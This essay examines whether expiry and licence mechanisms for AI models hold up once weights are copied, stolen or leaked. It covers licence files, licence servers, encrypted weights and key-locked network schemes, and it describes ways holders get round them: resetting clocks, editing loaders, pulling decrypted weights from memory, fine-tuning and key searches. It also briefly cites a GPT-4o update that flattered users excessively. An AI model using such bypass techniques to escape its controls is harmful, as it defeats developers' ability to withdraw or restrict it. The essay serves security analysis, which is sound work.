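# Whether Expiry Mechanisms Survive When AI Model Weights Are Copied or Leaked

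## What expiry means for a file of numbers

An expiry mechanism for an AI model is meant to make the model unusable, or less capable, after a set date or once permission to use it lapses. Software companies have sold trial versions and annual subscriptions on such terms for decades. AI developers have the same commercial reasons to use expiry mechanisms, as well as some safety reasons. But a trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone who holds a readable copy can choose the program that runs it. Whether an expiry mechanism survives copying therefore depends mostly on where its check takes place and who controls that place.

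### Weights and the programs that run them

During training, a computer compares a language model's predictions with large amounts of text and gradually adjusts billions of numbers to improve the predictions. The finished numbers are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour and as the product of a very resource-intensive training process. The weights and a description of the architecture (the number and size of the layers, and the operations and their order) together determine what the model computes.

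Weights do nothing by themselves. A separate program, the inference code, loads them into memory and does the arithmetic. For a language model, the program roughly does the following: it turns the user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies these by one table of weights after another, with some simpler operations in between, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It then picks a fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the process. None of these steps uses the date, so the same weights and input give the same probabilities in 2026 and in 2036, apart from small rounding differences between machines, unless somebody adds a step that supplies the date.

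The usual file format makes the separation between numbers and program very clear. It goes by the name of safetensors, and the company Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of downloadable models, designed it. According to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), one of the foundation's executives considers it a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone may download. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the format's documentation, gives the whole layout in a few lines:

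- The opening eight bytes state the length of a header.
- The header is a piece of structured text. For each table of weights it lists a name, a number type, a shape and the position where the table begins and ends.
- Everything after the header is raw numbers, with no gaps allowed.

In the documentation's example, a table of shape 1 × 16 × 256 in 16-bit numbers has 4,096 entries and fills 8,192 bytes. The header may also carry free-form notes, as pairs of text strings. A developer could write an expiry date there, but it would have no effect unless a program read it and acted on it. Hugging Face puts its own library for the format at about 400 lines of code, so a holder could write another loading program that ignores the date without much trouble.

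The safetensors format excludes code deliberately. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, by default saved them in an older format, pickle, which can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, from the research group EleutherAI, explains that a malicious pickle file posing as a model can give an attacker full control of the user's computer. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the company Stability AI therefore hired the security firm Trail of Bits (2023) to audit safetensors. The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. Their only finding about code execution concerned a utility for converting PyTorch files.

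A file format that could carry a working date check could also carry malware, so users have a good reason to refuse it even if they intend to honour their licence.

Because the file holds only numbers, many unrelated programs can run it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the model card for an open-weight model, gives instructions for Hugging Face's Transformers library, the server program vLLM, the desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio, and reference code in PyTorch and Triton. The holder also needs some information besides the weights. For instance, the card warns that the model works properly only with a particular conversation format, which OpenAI publishes. Someone who stole the weights of an unpublished model might lack such details at first, though a safetensors header, which lists every table's name and shape, would reveal much of the architecture.

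The hardware varies just as widely. vLLM's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a deployment guide for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, covers graphics processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, ordinary Intel server processors, and Google's TPU chips. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second line can copy in about 19 minutes. Holders can also store the numbers at lower precision to shrink the file. vLLM lists versions of about 70 and 40 gigabytes, and the same line would copy the smaller one in a little over five minutes.

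### Why a developer would want a model to expire

The simplest motive for expiry is commercial. A developer that licenses weights to a customer for a year would like the model to stop working when the customer stops paying. A contract can require this, but licence terms have a poor record of restraining people who already have the file. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

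Another motive for expiry is to withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have recalled the copies already downloaded. An expiry date looks attractive here because the developer would renew the model only if it was sound, and would not need to recall any copies.

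*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting operators deploy an AI system only for a limited period. The paper calls on developers to equip advanced systems with quantitative safety guarantees, which a verifier derives from a mathematical model of the system's environment. If a system does not pass verification again by the end of its period, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A short period makes verification easier because the verifier has to cover fewer future actions.

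The paper uses a formula in a footnote to make a point about uncertainty, but the formula also shows why short periods appeal. Suppose the mathematical model of the environment is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof of safety over *n* steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and about 37% over 1,000.

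Dalrymple and colleagues make the finite deployment period part of what they call the deployment infrastructure, the machinery an operator uses to run the system. They also mention AI hardware with a provable time limit ("mortal" hardware), but do not work out what happens to a copy of the weights that leaves the infrastructure. The proposal seems sensible for an operator who controls the machines and wants to comply, but it gives no assurance about anyone else's machines.

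VentureBeat reported on a different kind of expiry, a proposal to give models "expiration dates" like those on food labels because models become outdated as the world changes. The date would alert a developer that a model needs retraining, or start the retraining automatically. To illustrate the harm from outdated models, the article cites Zillow, a property company whose algorithm overestimated the value of houses it bought in late 2021 by $500 million or more. A user in that position wants the warning, so has no reason to disable it.

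In the same article, Andre Fu, then an undergraduate researcher at the University of Toronto, observed that a loaded model is just zeros and ones and asked, "how do we prevent the 'expiration mechanism' from getting stripped?" He added that people often pass models around internally without any protective packaging, so a leaked copy of such a model would have no expiry mechanism to strip. Bhuwan Dhingra, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought that for current models the mechanism would probably have to be at the API level, the interface through which users send requests to a model on someone else's machines.

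### The central argument

Fu's question generalises. Set out in steps, the argument against most expiry mechanisms runs:

1. The holder has plaintext weights (readable, neither encrypted nor scrambled) and knows the architecture.
2. Weights and architecture suffice to compute the model's output for any input. The computation needs nothing more from the developer.
3. The computation takes place on the holder's machine, so the holder chooses the inference code.
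4. An expiry check in the inference code, or in software around it, runs only if the holder chooses code that includes it.
5. Such a check therefore stops only the holders who keep it.

Developers often surround a model with filters, outside the weights, that block harmful requests or answers. Casper and colleagues write that these are "trivial for users with access to the model to disable". The same is true of a date check outside the weights.

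Many holders who could run a model past its licence will not do so. A hospital with a legal department has little to gain from it, and a plain reminder may work as well for such a customer as any technical barrier. Expiry checks can therefore still help honest users. The argument against them applies when a developer needs to stop someone who wants to keep running the model.

The argument also has premises that a developer can try to make false. Encryption keeps the holder from reading the weights. If the developer leaves out a piece of the model, the holder no longer has everything needed for the computation. Special hardware may keep the holder from freely choosing the inference code, even on a machine the holder owns.

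The argument also has a gap, because step 4 covers only checks outside the weights. A developer might instead train the model to behave badly after a certain date. Every copy would then carry that behaviour, and it would appear under any inference program that gave the model the date or a clue to it. To prevent this, the holder would have to withhold such information or change the weights, for example by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small amount of data. How much data, computation and skill this takes is an empirical question, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at most make the work onerous.

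### Stop rules and withheld parts

Given this argument, expiry mechanisms seem better sorted by whether the copied model is complete than by the technology they use. A *stop rule* is a mechanism that a developer adds to a complete, working model. A *withheld part* is something the model needs to work but the holder of the copy lacks, such as a decryption key or a share of the weights. A mechanism is a stop rule if removing it would make the model work again, and a withheld part if the holder would still have an unusable file.

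A licence check in a loading program is a stop rule. If the developer trains the weights to refuse to answer after 31 December, that is also a stop rule, though it may be harder to remove. Encrypted weights without their key are the clearest case of a withheld part. In a letter to the US government, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) described another, citing research on hardware-specific models, which would run only on certain restricted chips. A leaked copy of such a model would be useless to anyone without the chips.

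Stop rules and withheld parts can look alike. Suppose a model contacts the developer's server each morning before it starts work. If the server returns only a yes or no, the customer already has a complete model, and the daily call is a stop rule no matter how strongly the connection is encrypted. If the server sends numbers the model needs to compute anything useful, those numbers are a withheld part.

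Withholding a part of the model has its own weakness, because the developer must supply that part for the model to be of any use. Suppose a customer's licence runs from January to December, and the developer sends encrypted weights and provides the key while the licence is valid. A program decrypts the weights to run the model and keeps the plaintext numbers in memory while it runs. If the customer can read that memory, they can save the numbers to a disk in March. When the developer withdraws the key in December, the encrypted file becomes useless, but the March copy still runs because it doesn't need the key.

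The developer has to prevent copying at every moment of the licence, whereas the customer has to succeed only once, for about 19 minutes. Withdrawing a key prevents future decryption but doesn't reverse any that has already happened. Expiry therefore holds against an unwilling customer only if the customer was never able to read what the key unlocked.

### Who holds the copy

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A *licensed customer* is the easiest case, even when the customer has plaintext weights. The developer knows who the customer is and can sue, and the customer may want support and newer versions, so a stop rule backed by a contract has some force. But every customer is one more place from which weights can escape. MIRI argues that deploying models widely on consumer devices increases both the number of people who could share the file and the number of opportunities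 to steal it.

A thief who steals an encrypted weight file cannot run the model without the key. The file is unusable from the start, with no need for an expiry date, but the developer has to keep the key safe for as long as the weights matter. The thief can keep the file and decrypt it if the key leaks, even three years later.

The central argument applies to a thief with plaintext weights, who has no contract to lose and no reason to keep a stop rule. The likelihood of such a theft depends on the developer's security. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report that the security company's chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights, covers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and defines five levels of security against them. Expiry plays little part at this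 stage. A customer who secretly kept a readable copy is in much the same technical position as the thief, but the developer knows the customer's name and address.

The *public after a leak* may hold the same file as a single thief, but the number of holders changes the problem. A trained-in stop rule that takes an expert a month to remove might deter most individual holders. After a leak, only one of them has to do the work, because that person can share the altered weights with everyone else. The developer also has nobody left whose renewal it could refuse.

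The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked in 2023. In early 2024, an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan to weights belonging to the French developer Mistral. The model circulated under the name Miqu, and Mistral acknowledged the leak. MIRI cites both cases as precedents for weights becoming widely available without the developer's consent. Known leaks are a poor measure of how many copies are outside developers' control, because a thief who wants to use a model privately has no motive to post it.

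Once copies are public, whether through a leak or a deliberate release, the developer cannot decommission the model. PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights*, an entry in a database of AI risks, attributes this to the developer's loss of control over the model and its use. Casper and colleagues are slightly more careful, noting that ending service for a model can make it much harder to obtain. This helps when most users take whatever the main repository offers. But they know of no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing existing copies.

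MIRI finds that there is likely no way to regain control over widely available weights unless the developer has used methods such as hardware-specific models or "self-destructing" models, which developers train to be particularly hard for others to fine-tune for specified tasks. MIRI adds that self-destructing methods would not make it safe to release a model that already has dangerous abilities, because nobody would need to fine-tune it to use them. The developer has to build in either method before the weights are released or leaked.

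## Expiry checks in the software around the model

The simplest expiry mechanism comes from ordinary software. The developer supplies the model with a program that loads it, and the program checks a licence before starting work. Developers can strengthen this check in several ways, some of which work quite well against particular people.

### A licence file and a clock

Suppose a company licenses a model until 31 December 2026. Each time someone starts it, the loading program (the loader, for short) does roughly this:

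1. It reads a licence file, which contains the customer's name, the model's name and the end date.
2. It checks the developer's digital signature on the licence.
3. It takes today's date from the computer's clock.
4. If the end date has passed, it prints an error and stops. Otherwise it loads the weights.

The signature keeps the customer from editing the end date. The developer computes it from the licence text with a secret key, and the loader checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't make them. If the customer changes 2026 to 2036, the signature no longer matches the text. This part of the design is sound, and an attacker has little reason to forge a signature because the rest of the design is much easier to get around.

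Anyone who administers a computer can set its date, and on an isolated machine the software has no outside source to check that date against. A more careful loader records the latest date it has read and refuses to start if the clock has gone backwards. But that record is stored on the customer's disk, so the customer can alter it too. Strict clock checks can also lock out honest customers whose machines show the wrong date after a repair or a flat battery.

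The comparison in step 4 is equally vulnerable. A program on the customer's machine makes the comparison, then either loads the model or blocks loading. A customer with enough skill can run an altered copy of the program that loads the model whatever the result. How much skill this takes depends on whether the developer published the loader's source code or only a compiled version.

The customer may not need the developer's loader at all, since any suitable program can load plaintext weights. An unusual file format may not prevent this. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* presents a tool that converts models out of TFLite, Google's format for phones. It automatically converted 92.6% of 244 models. The tool was built to study misleading inputs, but a model it converts no longer depends on the program that contained the date check.

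Customers can also share a licence file. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of models inside phone apps, found that app makers usually shipped the licence for a third-party model unprotected inside the app. In 60 cases different companies used the same licence, and one of these licences was shared by 12 companies. Some of the companies may have been affiliates, though the researchers suspected illegal use. A developer can tie a licence to one app or one device, but then the loader has to check the app or device too.

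### Asking a server for permission

An obvious fix is to move the date comparison to the developer's server. The loader sends its licence number at each start, and the server checks the date against its own clock and returns a signed yes or no. The developer can also withdraw permission early and notice when a dozen companies use one licence. To prevent a customer from recording one "yes" and replaying it for years, the loader puts a fresh random number in each request and accepts only a signed answer that contains the same number.

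Face++, a supplier of face recognition software, sold both offline and online licences when Sun and colleagues wrote. An offline licence cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year for any number of devices, and Face++ could not control how many there were or who owned them. With online licences, it could count devices and charge for them. Its face-landmark software, which locates points such as the corners of the eyes, cost $10,000 for up to 10,000 authorisations.

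A licence server stops a customer who can only change the clock, but it is much less effective against one who can alter the loader, because the altered program can skip the licence check.

The server check also has to handle outages. If the loader refuses to start when it can't reach the server, a hospital loses its model whenever its connection fails. If the loader starts anyway, the customer can avoid the check by disconnecting the machine. One compromise is a grace period of, say, seven days without contact, but the loader has to measure it on the customer's clock, which the customer can set back. An online check also won't work for some customers who want a local model because their machines have no outside connection.

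### Encrypting the model file

A stronger fix is to encrypt the weights and give the loader the key only after the licence check succeeds. Sun and colleagues found this arrangement in commercial phone software. Removing the licence check is no longer enough, because neither the altered loader nor any other program can read the file without the key. Someone who copies the encrypted file from a website or a stray backup disk does not get the key with it.

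This protection takes little computing time. In *SoK*, a survey and test of methods for stealing models from devices, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that a Pixel 6 phone took 0.02 seconds to decrypt a one-megabyte file with AES, the standard encryption method. They consider even traditional encryption highly effective against large-scale copying of models out of app packages.

If the developer hides the decryption key inside the app, everyone who has the app also has the key. A server that releases the key only to valid licensees protects the weights better, because no one else can decrypt a copied file. But no way of delivering the key protects the weights once the model is running.

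The reason lies in the arithmetic. As VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Deep Learning*, explain, each artificial neuron in a network computes a weighted sum

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *wₙaₙ* + *b*,

where the *a*'s are the outputs of earlier neurons and the *w*'s and *b* are numbers from the model file. With weights 0.5 and −2, inputs 4 and 1, and *b* = 1, the sum is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Encryption replaces 0.5 with a string of bits that looks random. If the processor multiplied that string by 4, the result would have nothing to do with 2. An ordinary processor therefore needs the real 0.5, and the loader has to put it in memory where the processor can fetch it.

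Phones and computers normally let their owner inspect the memory a running model uses. VanNostrand and colleagues assume that a user who controls the operating system can leak anything stored there unencrypted. Decrypting one layer of the model at a time would expose less at any moment, but a language model typically uses all its layers for every fragment of text it produces, so the complete set of weights passes through memory repeatedly. Some cryptographic methods compute on encrypted numbers, and some processors hide part of their memory from the owner, but standard file encryption includes neither.

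Encryption at rest, which protects a stored file, therefore stops protecting a model once it is in use. Samsung's Knox and Apple's Core ML both offer it for models on phones. According to Nayan and colleagues, both decrypt the model into the device's memory, where it works like any plaintext model. An attacker then needs a licensed, running copy and the skill to find the weights in memory. That excludes most people, but a customer unwilling to let the model expire already has the running copy.

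### Microsoft's offline containers

Microsoft combines several of these pieces in one product. It sells speech recognition, translation and document-reading models in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Customers run the containers on their own machines, and one version needs no internet connection.

Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* describes how customers run the document-reading models offline in a container. The customer starts the container once with a connection, and it downloads a licence file that is valid for running the container only until its expiration date. The customer has to supply this file at every start, along with a folder where the container records its usage.

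Microsoft says in its general guide to offline containers that the licence files are also the keys that decrypt certain files inside each container, so a customer who installs a newer container may need a new licence. Customers pay in advance for plans that run for a calendar year. Microsoft also vets applicants, who must be strategic customers or partners with a reason to work offline.

In the forum post *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Ghosh (2024) asked how to extend the licence of a customer who was trying out Microsoft's offline speech recognition. The container had printed a warning that its licence would expire in three days, on 11 February. Most customers who encounter an expiry date probably do so this way, by reading a warning and asking the supplier for an extension.

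Someone who obtains the container without a licence lacks the key to its encrypted files, but the licensed customer has had the key, along with the licence file, since the first day. Nothing disappears from the customer's disk on the end date. Judging from Microsoft's description, the container stops because its software compares dates, so for this customer expiry is a stop rule. Neither guide mentions a defence against a changed clock. The vetting and the contract presumably provide much of the protection.

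### What researchers recovered from phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* tested how well such protections held up in real products. The study is six years old and predates language models on phones, but it was unusually thorough. Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. They wrote a program that searched each app for machine learning software and model files, then measured how random each model file looked. On a scale from 0 to 8, encrypted files score very close to 8, while unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5.

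The program found 1,468 apps with models on the device. In 602 of them (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone could obtain them by downloading and unpacking the app. Only 26% of the apps with models on Google Play encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant, the largest of the three collections.

To test the encrypted models, the researchers acted as a knowledgeable but not especially skilled customer would, running apps on their own phones and searching memory for decrypted models. They analysed 82 apps, got the model to run in 29, and recovered it from 18 of those (62%, although the paper gives 66%). One loan app had encrypted its models separately, packed them together and encrypted the package again. The researchers still found readable models, because the app had to remove every layer of encryption before using them. Many apps bought models from the same suppliers,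 so the 18 recovered models appeared, with the same protection, in 347 apps.

The study is good evidence that encryption often failed to keep a model from the phone's owner, but weaker evidence for an exact rate such as 62%. The researchers favoured apps that looked easy and allowed two hours for each. In 53 of the 82 apps they never got a model running, often because the app demanded a local bank account or a phone number from a particular region, which a genuine customer would have had. They also deliberately kept their tools simple, and regard their results as a lower bound.

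Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors. Five replied, and two of those said they lacked a practical way to protect their models.

Nayan and colleagues repeated part of the work on about 210,000 Android app packages from 2020 onwards. These contained about 16,500 models, of which about 3,000 were distinct. The earlier study's program could read 48.81% of all the models, and 33.83% of the distinct ones, directly from the packages. The two studies don't establish a trend, because the 41% in the 2020 study is a share of apps rather than models. But within the newer collection, the readable share rose between 2020 and 2023. Nayan and colleagues suspect that available protections are too closely tied to one vendor or one type of machine learning software.

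Nayan and colleagues had much less success recovering encrypted models from memory than the 2020 attempt. They tried Sun and colleagues' tool on 10 models and obtained nothing complete and usable. Some apps would not run under observation or required a registration the researchers could not supply. The tool also had difficulty identifying where a model began and ended in memory. Nayan and colleagues conclude that such attacks need manual work on each app and are hard to carry out on a large scale. This difficulty gives developers only limited assurance about expiry, since a customer who wants to keep one model has to extract only that one.

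The models that Sun and colleagues recovered were small, the largest about 20 megabytes. Research on language models on phones offers more threat analysis than measurement. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a design for protecting such models with the phone's hardware, cites an earlier study for the claim that most apps leave their models unprotected, while others encrypt the file but leave readable weights in memory. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, assume that a device's owner can see a local model's code, parameters and memory, and they found a weakness common to several published schemes for scrambling the weights. A larger model takes longer to copy, but its weights go through the same kind of multiplication, so there seems little reason to expect file encryption alone to protect language models any better.

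*Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 papers by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), notes that some language models now run inside web browsers. To run one, the browser has to download the weights to the visitor's computer, along with the web page's code and any date check it contains. About half the review's papers on defences deal with theft of models or other intellectual property, but few of the defences they propose seem to have reached ordinary apps.

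### Scattered checks and the value of delay

Developers can also make expiry checks harder to find by having the loader compare dates in many places, perhaps fifty, mixed in with unrelated code. Some of the checks might also test whether others are still intact. If an attacker disables forty-nine of them, the remaining one can still make the program fail an hour later for no visible reason. Finding it may take days or weeks of skilled work.

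Scattering checks works best when they are part of the same program as the thing they protect. A computer game's rules and graphics run through its code, so replacing that code would mean rewriting much of the game. An AI model doesn't depend on its loader in this way. If the weights are encrypted, the attacker needs the loader to decrypt them only once, and can leave all fifty checks in place. The record of game copy protection therefore rather overstates what scattered checks could do for a model.

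Copy protection for games has a better record than its reputation among players suggests. William Volckmann, a researcher at the Institute for Private Capital, studied 86 Steam games released between September 2014 and December 2022 that used Denuvo, a well-known protection system. He estimated that a game earned about 20% less if crackers broke the protection in the release week than if it had held, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). The loss was 5% if they took six weeks and close to zero after twelve. For a game that would otherwise have earned $10 million, delaying the crack from the release week to week six would save about $1.5 million. The percentages are rough because Volckmann used player reviews and player counts as proxies for sales, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

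So even in the worst case, a game kept about four fifths of its revenue. Most buyers still paid even though a free copy existed, whether from honesty, convenience or fear of malware. Thirty-day trial software relies on much the same behaviour. Its vendor can accept that some people will reset their clocks, since many of them would never have bought the program. The message on day thirty prompts everyone else to pay or stop. A date check on a licensed model should prompt most businesses to do the same.

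Delaying an attacker is less useful for expiry checks than for game copy protection, because an expiry check has to hold later. Copy protection earns its money in the first weeks after release, when crackers have only just seen the game. heise online's *Games* reports Volckmann's conclusion that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with minimal losses. An expiry check on a one-year licence has no visible effect until the last day, when the customer has already had the software for a year. A defence that takes a skilled person three months to break would therefore work well for a game publisher, but the holder of a one-year model licence could start in January and break it by April, eight months before the licence expires.

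Models lose value as they age, which makes a weak expiry check less of a problem for a developer concerned about payment. By the end of a year's licence, the customer may prefer a newer model to an old one without support or updates, and then the check only has to serve as a reminder to renew. This doesn't help a developer that set the date for safety reasons if the old model can still do the harm it was worried about.

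## Weights that work only with a key

A model whose loader checks the date would work just as well without the check. Several research groups have instead tried to make the network's own calculations depend on a secret key, so that a copied file gives bad answers without it. Editing the loader does not supply the withheld key.

*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) classes key-based schemes as access control, in contrast to watermarks, which can only help an owner prove a theft afterwards. Almost all the published designs protect image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed number of classes. Guessing on a ten-class task gives an accuracy of about 10%, so a good lock should reduce accuracy without the key to roughly that level.

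### A layer with secret scaling

A very small example shows the principle. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes two scores:

cat = 3*a* + *b*  and  dog = *a* + 2*b*.

For a picture of a cat with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the scores are 7 and 4, so the network correctly answers "cat". Before shipping the model, the developer picks two secret factors, 4 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, and divides the weights by them. The file now contains

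cat = 0.75*a* + 2*b*  and  dog = 0.25*a* + 4*b*.

The inference code multiplies the inputs by the factors in the user's key before it applies these weights.

| Key | Scaled inputs | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right key (4 and 0.5) | 8 and 0.5 | 7 | 4 | cat |
| No key | 2 and 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | dog |
| Wrong key (1 and 2) | 2 and 2 | 5.5 | 8.5 | dog |
| Nearly right key (4 and 1) | 8 and 1 | 8 | 6 | cat |

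A developer can also store the weights in a shuffled (permuted) order and record in the key which input belongs with which weight.

The last row of the table points to a weakness in scaling. A slightly wrong key gives slightly wrong scores, and a classifier still answers correctly if the right score is highest. With ordinary encryption, a key that is wrong in one digit is normally as useless as any other wrong key.

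*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies secret scaling to six image classifiers. The scheme, KeyObf, multiplies the output of one layer by a small factor α and restores it later in the network by multiplying by 1/α. It splits 1/α into two factors, storing one in the file and the other in the key. If α is 0.25, 1/α is 4, which the developer might split into 0.2 in the file and 20 in the key. Without the key, the later layers receive numbers 20 times too small. With the key, average accuracy was 71.38%, compared with 71.39% for the unprotected models, but the average time per inference rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds.

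KeyObf also checks the user's credential before it runs. Song and colleagues tested the effect of bypassing this check. A version without the split factors worked normally, while the full version gave invalid output. The test clearly shows the difference between a stop rule and a withheld part.

Song and colleagues also measured how exact the key has to be. In one configuration of a network called ResNet56, the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy when all the key factors were up to 4.8% too low or 3.2% too high. In another, it tolerated errors of about 20% either way. They then tried to find a working key using 100 labelled pictures and at most 2,000 attempts. They succeeded in all three trials when the key had 10 factors, in one of three when it had 22, and in none when it had 352.

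Using more factors evidently helps against this kind of search. But the search used only the model's error on the labelled pictures, and someone who has the file can also use the weights. The paper reports no attempt to retrain the model.

Before releasing the key factors, the inference library also computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the model and the library, and compares it with the one in the credential. Song and colleagues explain that this check is meant to catch credentials used with the wrong model by mistake, and that it "does not provide a tamper-resistance guarantee". The user can alter this library, just as they can alter any other loader.

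### Encrypting every parameter

Alam and Mukhopadhyay (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, use pieces of conventional encryption. For each parameter, the developer's program does the following:

1. It derives a subkey from a single master key.
2. It writes the parameter in binary and flips each bit where the subkey has a 1.
3. It looks the result up in a substitution table from AES and stores what it finds there.

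The user supplies the master key with every query, and the inference code reverses the steps before it does the arithmetic. Deep-Lock is much simpler than full AES, which repeats its substitutions over many rounds and mixes the data in between. The Deep-Lock paper contains no proof that the scheme is as hard to break as AES.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay locked three image classifiers with 86,166, 180,438 and 1,250,858 parameters. The right key restored the original accuracy, while accuracy with 100 random wrong keys was, on average, no better than guessing. The 70-billion-parameter language model used as an example earlier has more than 50,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these classifiers. In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023), Chen, Zheng and colleagues later tried Deep-Lock on bigger image classifiers. Deep-Lock doubled the file sizes and increased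 the time a network called ResNet-18 took to process 1,000 pictures from 0.76 to 1.80 seconds.

Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested only one attack, fine-tuning. They gave the attacker the locked weights and 10% of the training data, and the accuracy never rose above guessing. In a similar attack on an earlier hardware-assisted lock, the attacker reached 82.43% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 78.53% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

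One of the three tasks was recognising handwritten digits, where 10% of the data is 6,000 pictures. A small network trained from scratch on that many digits normally does far better than guessing. The test therefore suggests that the encrypted weights were a terrible starting point, but it doesn't show that the attacker could not have obtained a working model. For a large model that would cost millions to retrain, making the weights useless as a starting point still achieves most of what a developer wants.

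Alam and Mukhopadhyay also argue that Deep-Lock makes direct theft harder because the unlocked model never stays in memory. But the real weights must be in memory during each query, as the previous section explained, and a customer who knows the master key can decrypt the file at any time. For models on devices, Alam and Mukhopadhyay propose keeping the key in a security chip, which they assume nobody can read. That would hide the key, but the real weights would still be in memory during each query.

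### Passports and neuron passwords

Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which multiply each channel of the signal (roughly, the response to one kind of visual feature) by a learned scale γ and add a learned shift β. Instead of storing γ and β, a passport layer computes them from its other weights and a passport, a secret set of numbers that the user supplies with every query. A wrong passport produces the wrong scales, much as a wrong key did in the cat and dog example.

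In *AUTHNET*, Cai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested passports as an alternative to their own method. A passport version of ResNet18 reached 89.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the right passport, compared with 91.41% for the ordinary network, and took 17.65% longer to produce an output. The passport version of AlexNet, an older design, was slightly more accurate than the original. Without a passport, the models produced no output.

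Cai and colleagues then tested an attack that adds one layer to each locked model and trains only that layer on 20% of the CIFAR-10 data. The passport version of ResNet18 recovered to 59.48% accuracy, while that of AlexNet stayed at 13.32%. The comparison covers only two networks and comes from the inventors of a competing method. Even so, the attack on ResNet18 recovered substantial accuracy without changing any of the original weights.

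EdgePro, a method from Chen and colleagues, puts the secret in the neurons instead. It picks 5% of the neurons in each layer at random, assigns each a fixed output value, and gives each layer a scale factor. The developer then trains the network alternately on correct labels, with those neurons held at their secret values, and on wrong labels, with the neurons free. A VGG-16 network reached 88.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the program set the neurons correctly and 13.15% when it did not. Results were similar on eleven other image classifiers.

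Chen and colleagues also attacked EdgePro by searching for the secret neurons in a small digit-recognition network, assuming the attacker already knew the scale factors. In one case with a single secret neuron, the search took 16 seconds and restored 97.90% accuracy. It found a different neuron and value that worked nearly as well as the secret ones, so more than one key could unlock the network.

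With two secret neurons, the search took about 13 hours when the attacker knew which layers to search, and ran out of time otherwise. Chen and colleagues conclude that with many secret neurons, the search would cost far more than training a new model. This seems plausible for a search that tries neurons one by one, but it is little evidence about cleverer methods. Their pruning test was less reassuring for small networks. When they removed 60% of the neurons, the digit network's accuracy without the password rose from about 11% to as much as 62%, whereas the larger networks stayed below 23%.

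### Networks that expect a key in the picture

AuthNet, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, leaves the network's structure and inference code unchanged and puts the key into the input. The developer starts from a trained classifier and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Choose a layer in the middle of the network and pick out some neurons there that are usually almost silent. About 5% of the layer is enough.
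2. Compute a faint pattern that, when applied to any picture, makes those neurons respond strongly and disturbs the others as little as possible. This pattern is the key.
3. Retrain the layers after that point on two sets of pictures. Those with the pattern keep their correct labels, and those without it get random labels.

The user applies the key to each picture by computing *mask* × *picture* + *offset*, where the mask and offset are the two parts of the pattern. Cai and colleagues tried this on six networks.

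| Network | Original accuracy | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.66% | 98.38% | 15.62% |
| AlexNet | 88.02% | 85.58% | 34.84% |
| VGG13 | 87.87% | 86.95% | 23.03% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 86.69% | 88.11% | 26.02% |
| ResNet18 | 92.00% | 90.63% | 21.70% |
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 74.54% | 13.98% |

The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy of 22.03% for users without the key and an accuracy loss of 1.18% for legitimate users. The individual results average 22.53% and 0.97 percentage points, but these differences are too small to matter. Without the key, AlexNet still reaches 34.84%, well above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, though few customers would pay for a classifier that is wrong about two-thirds of the time.

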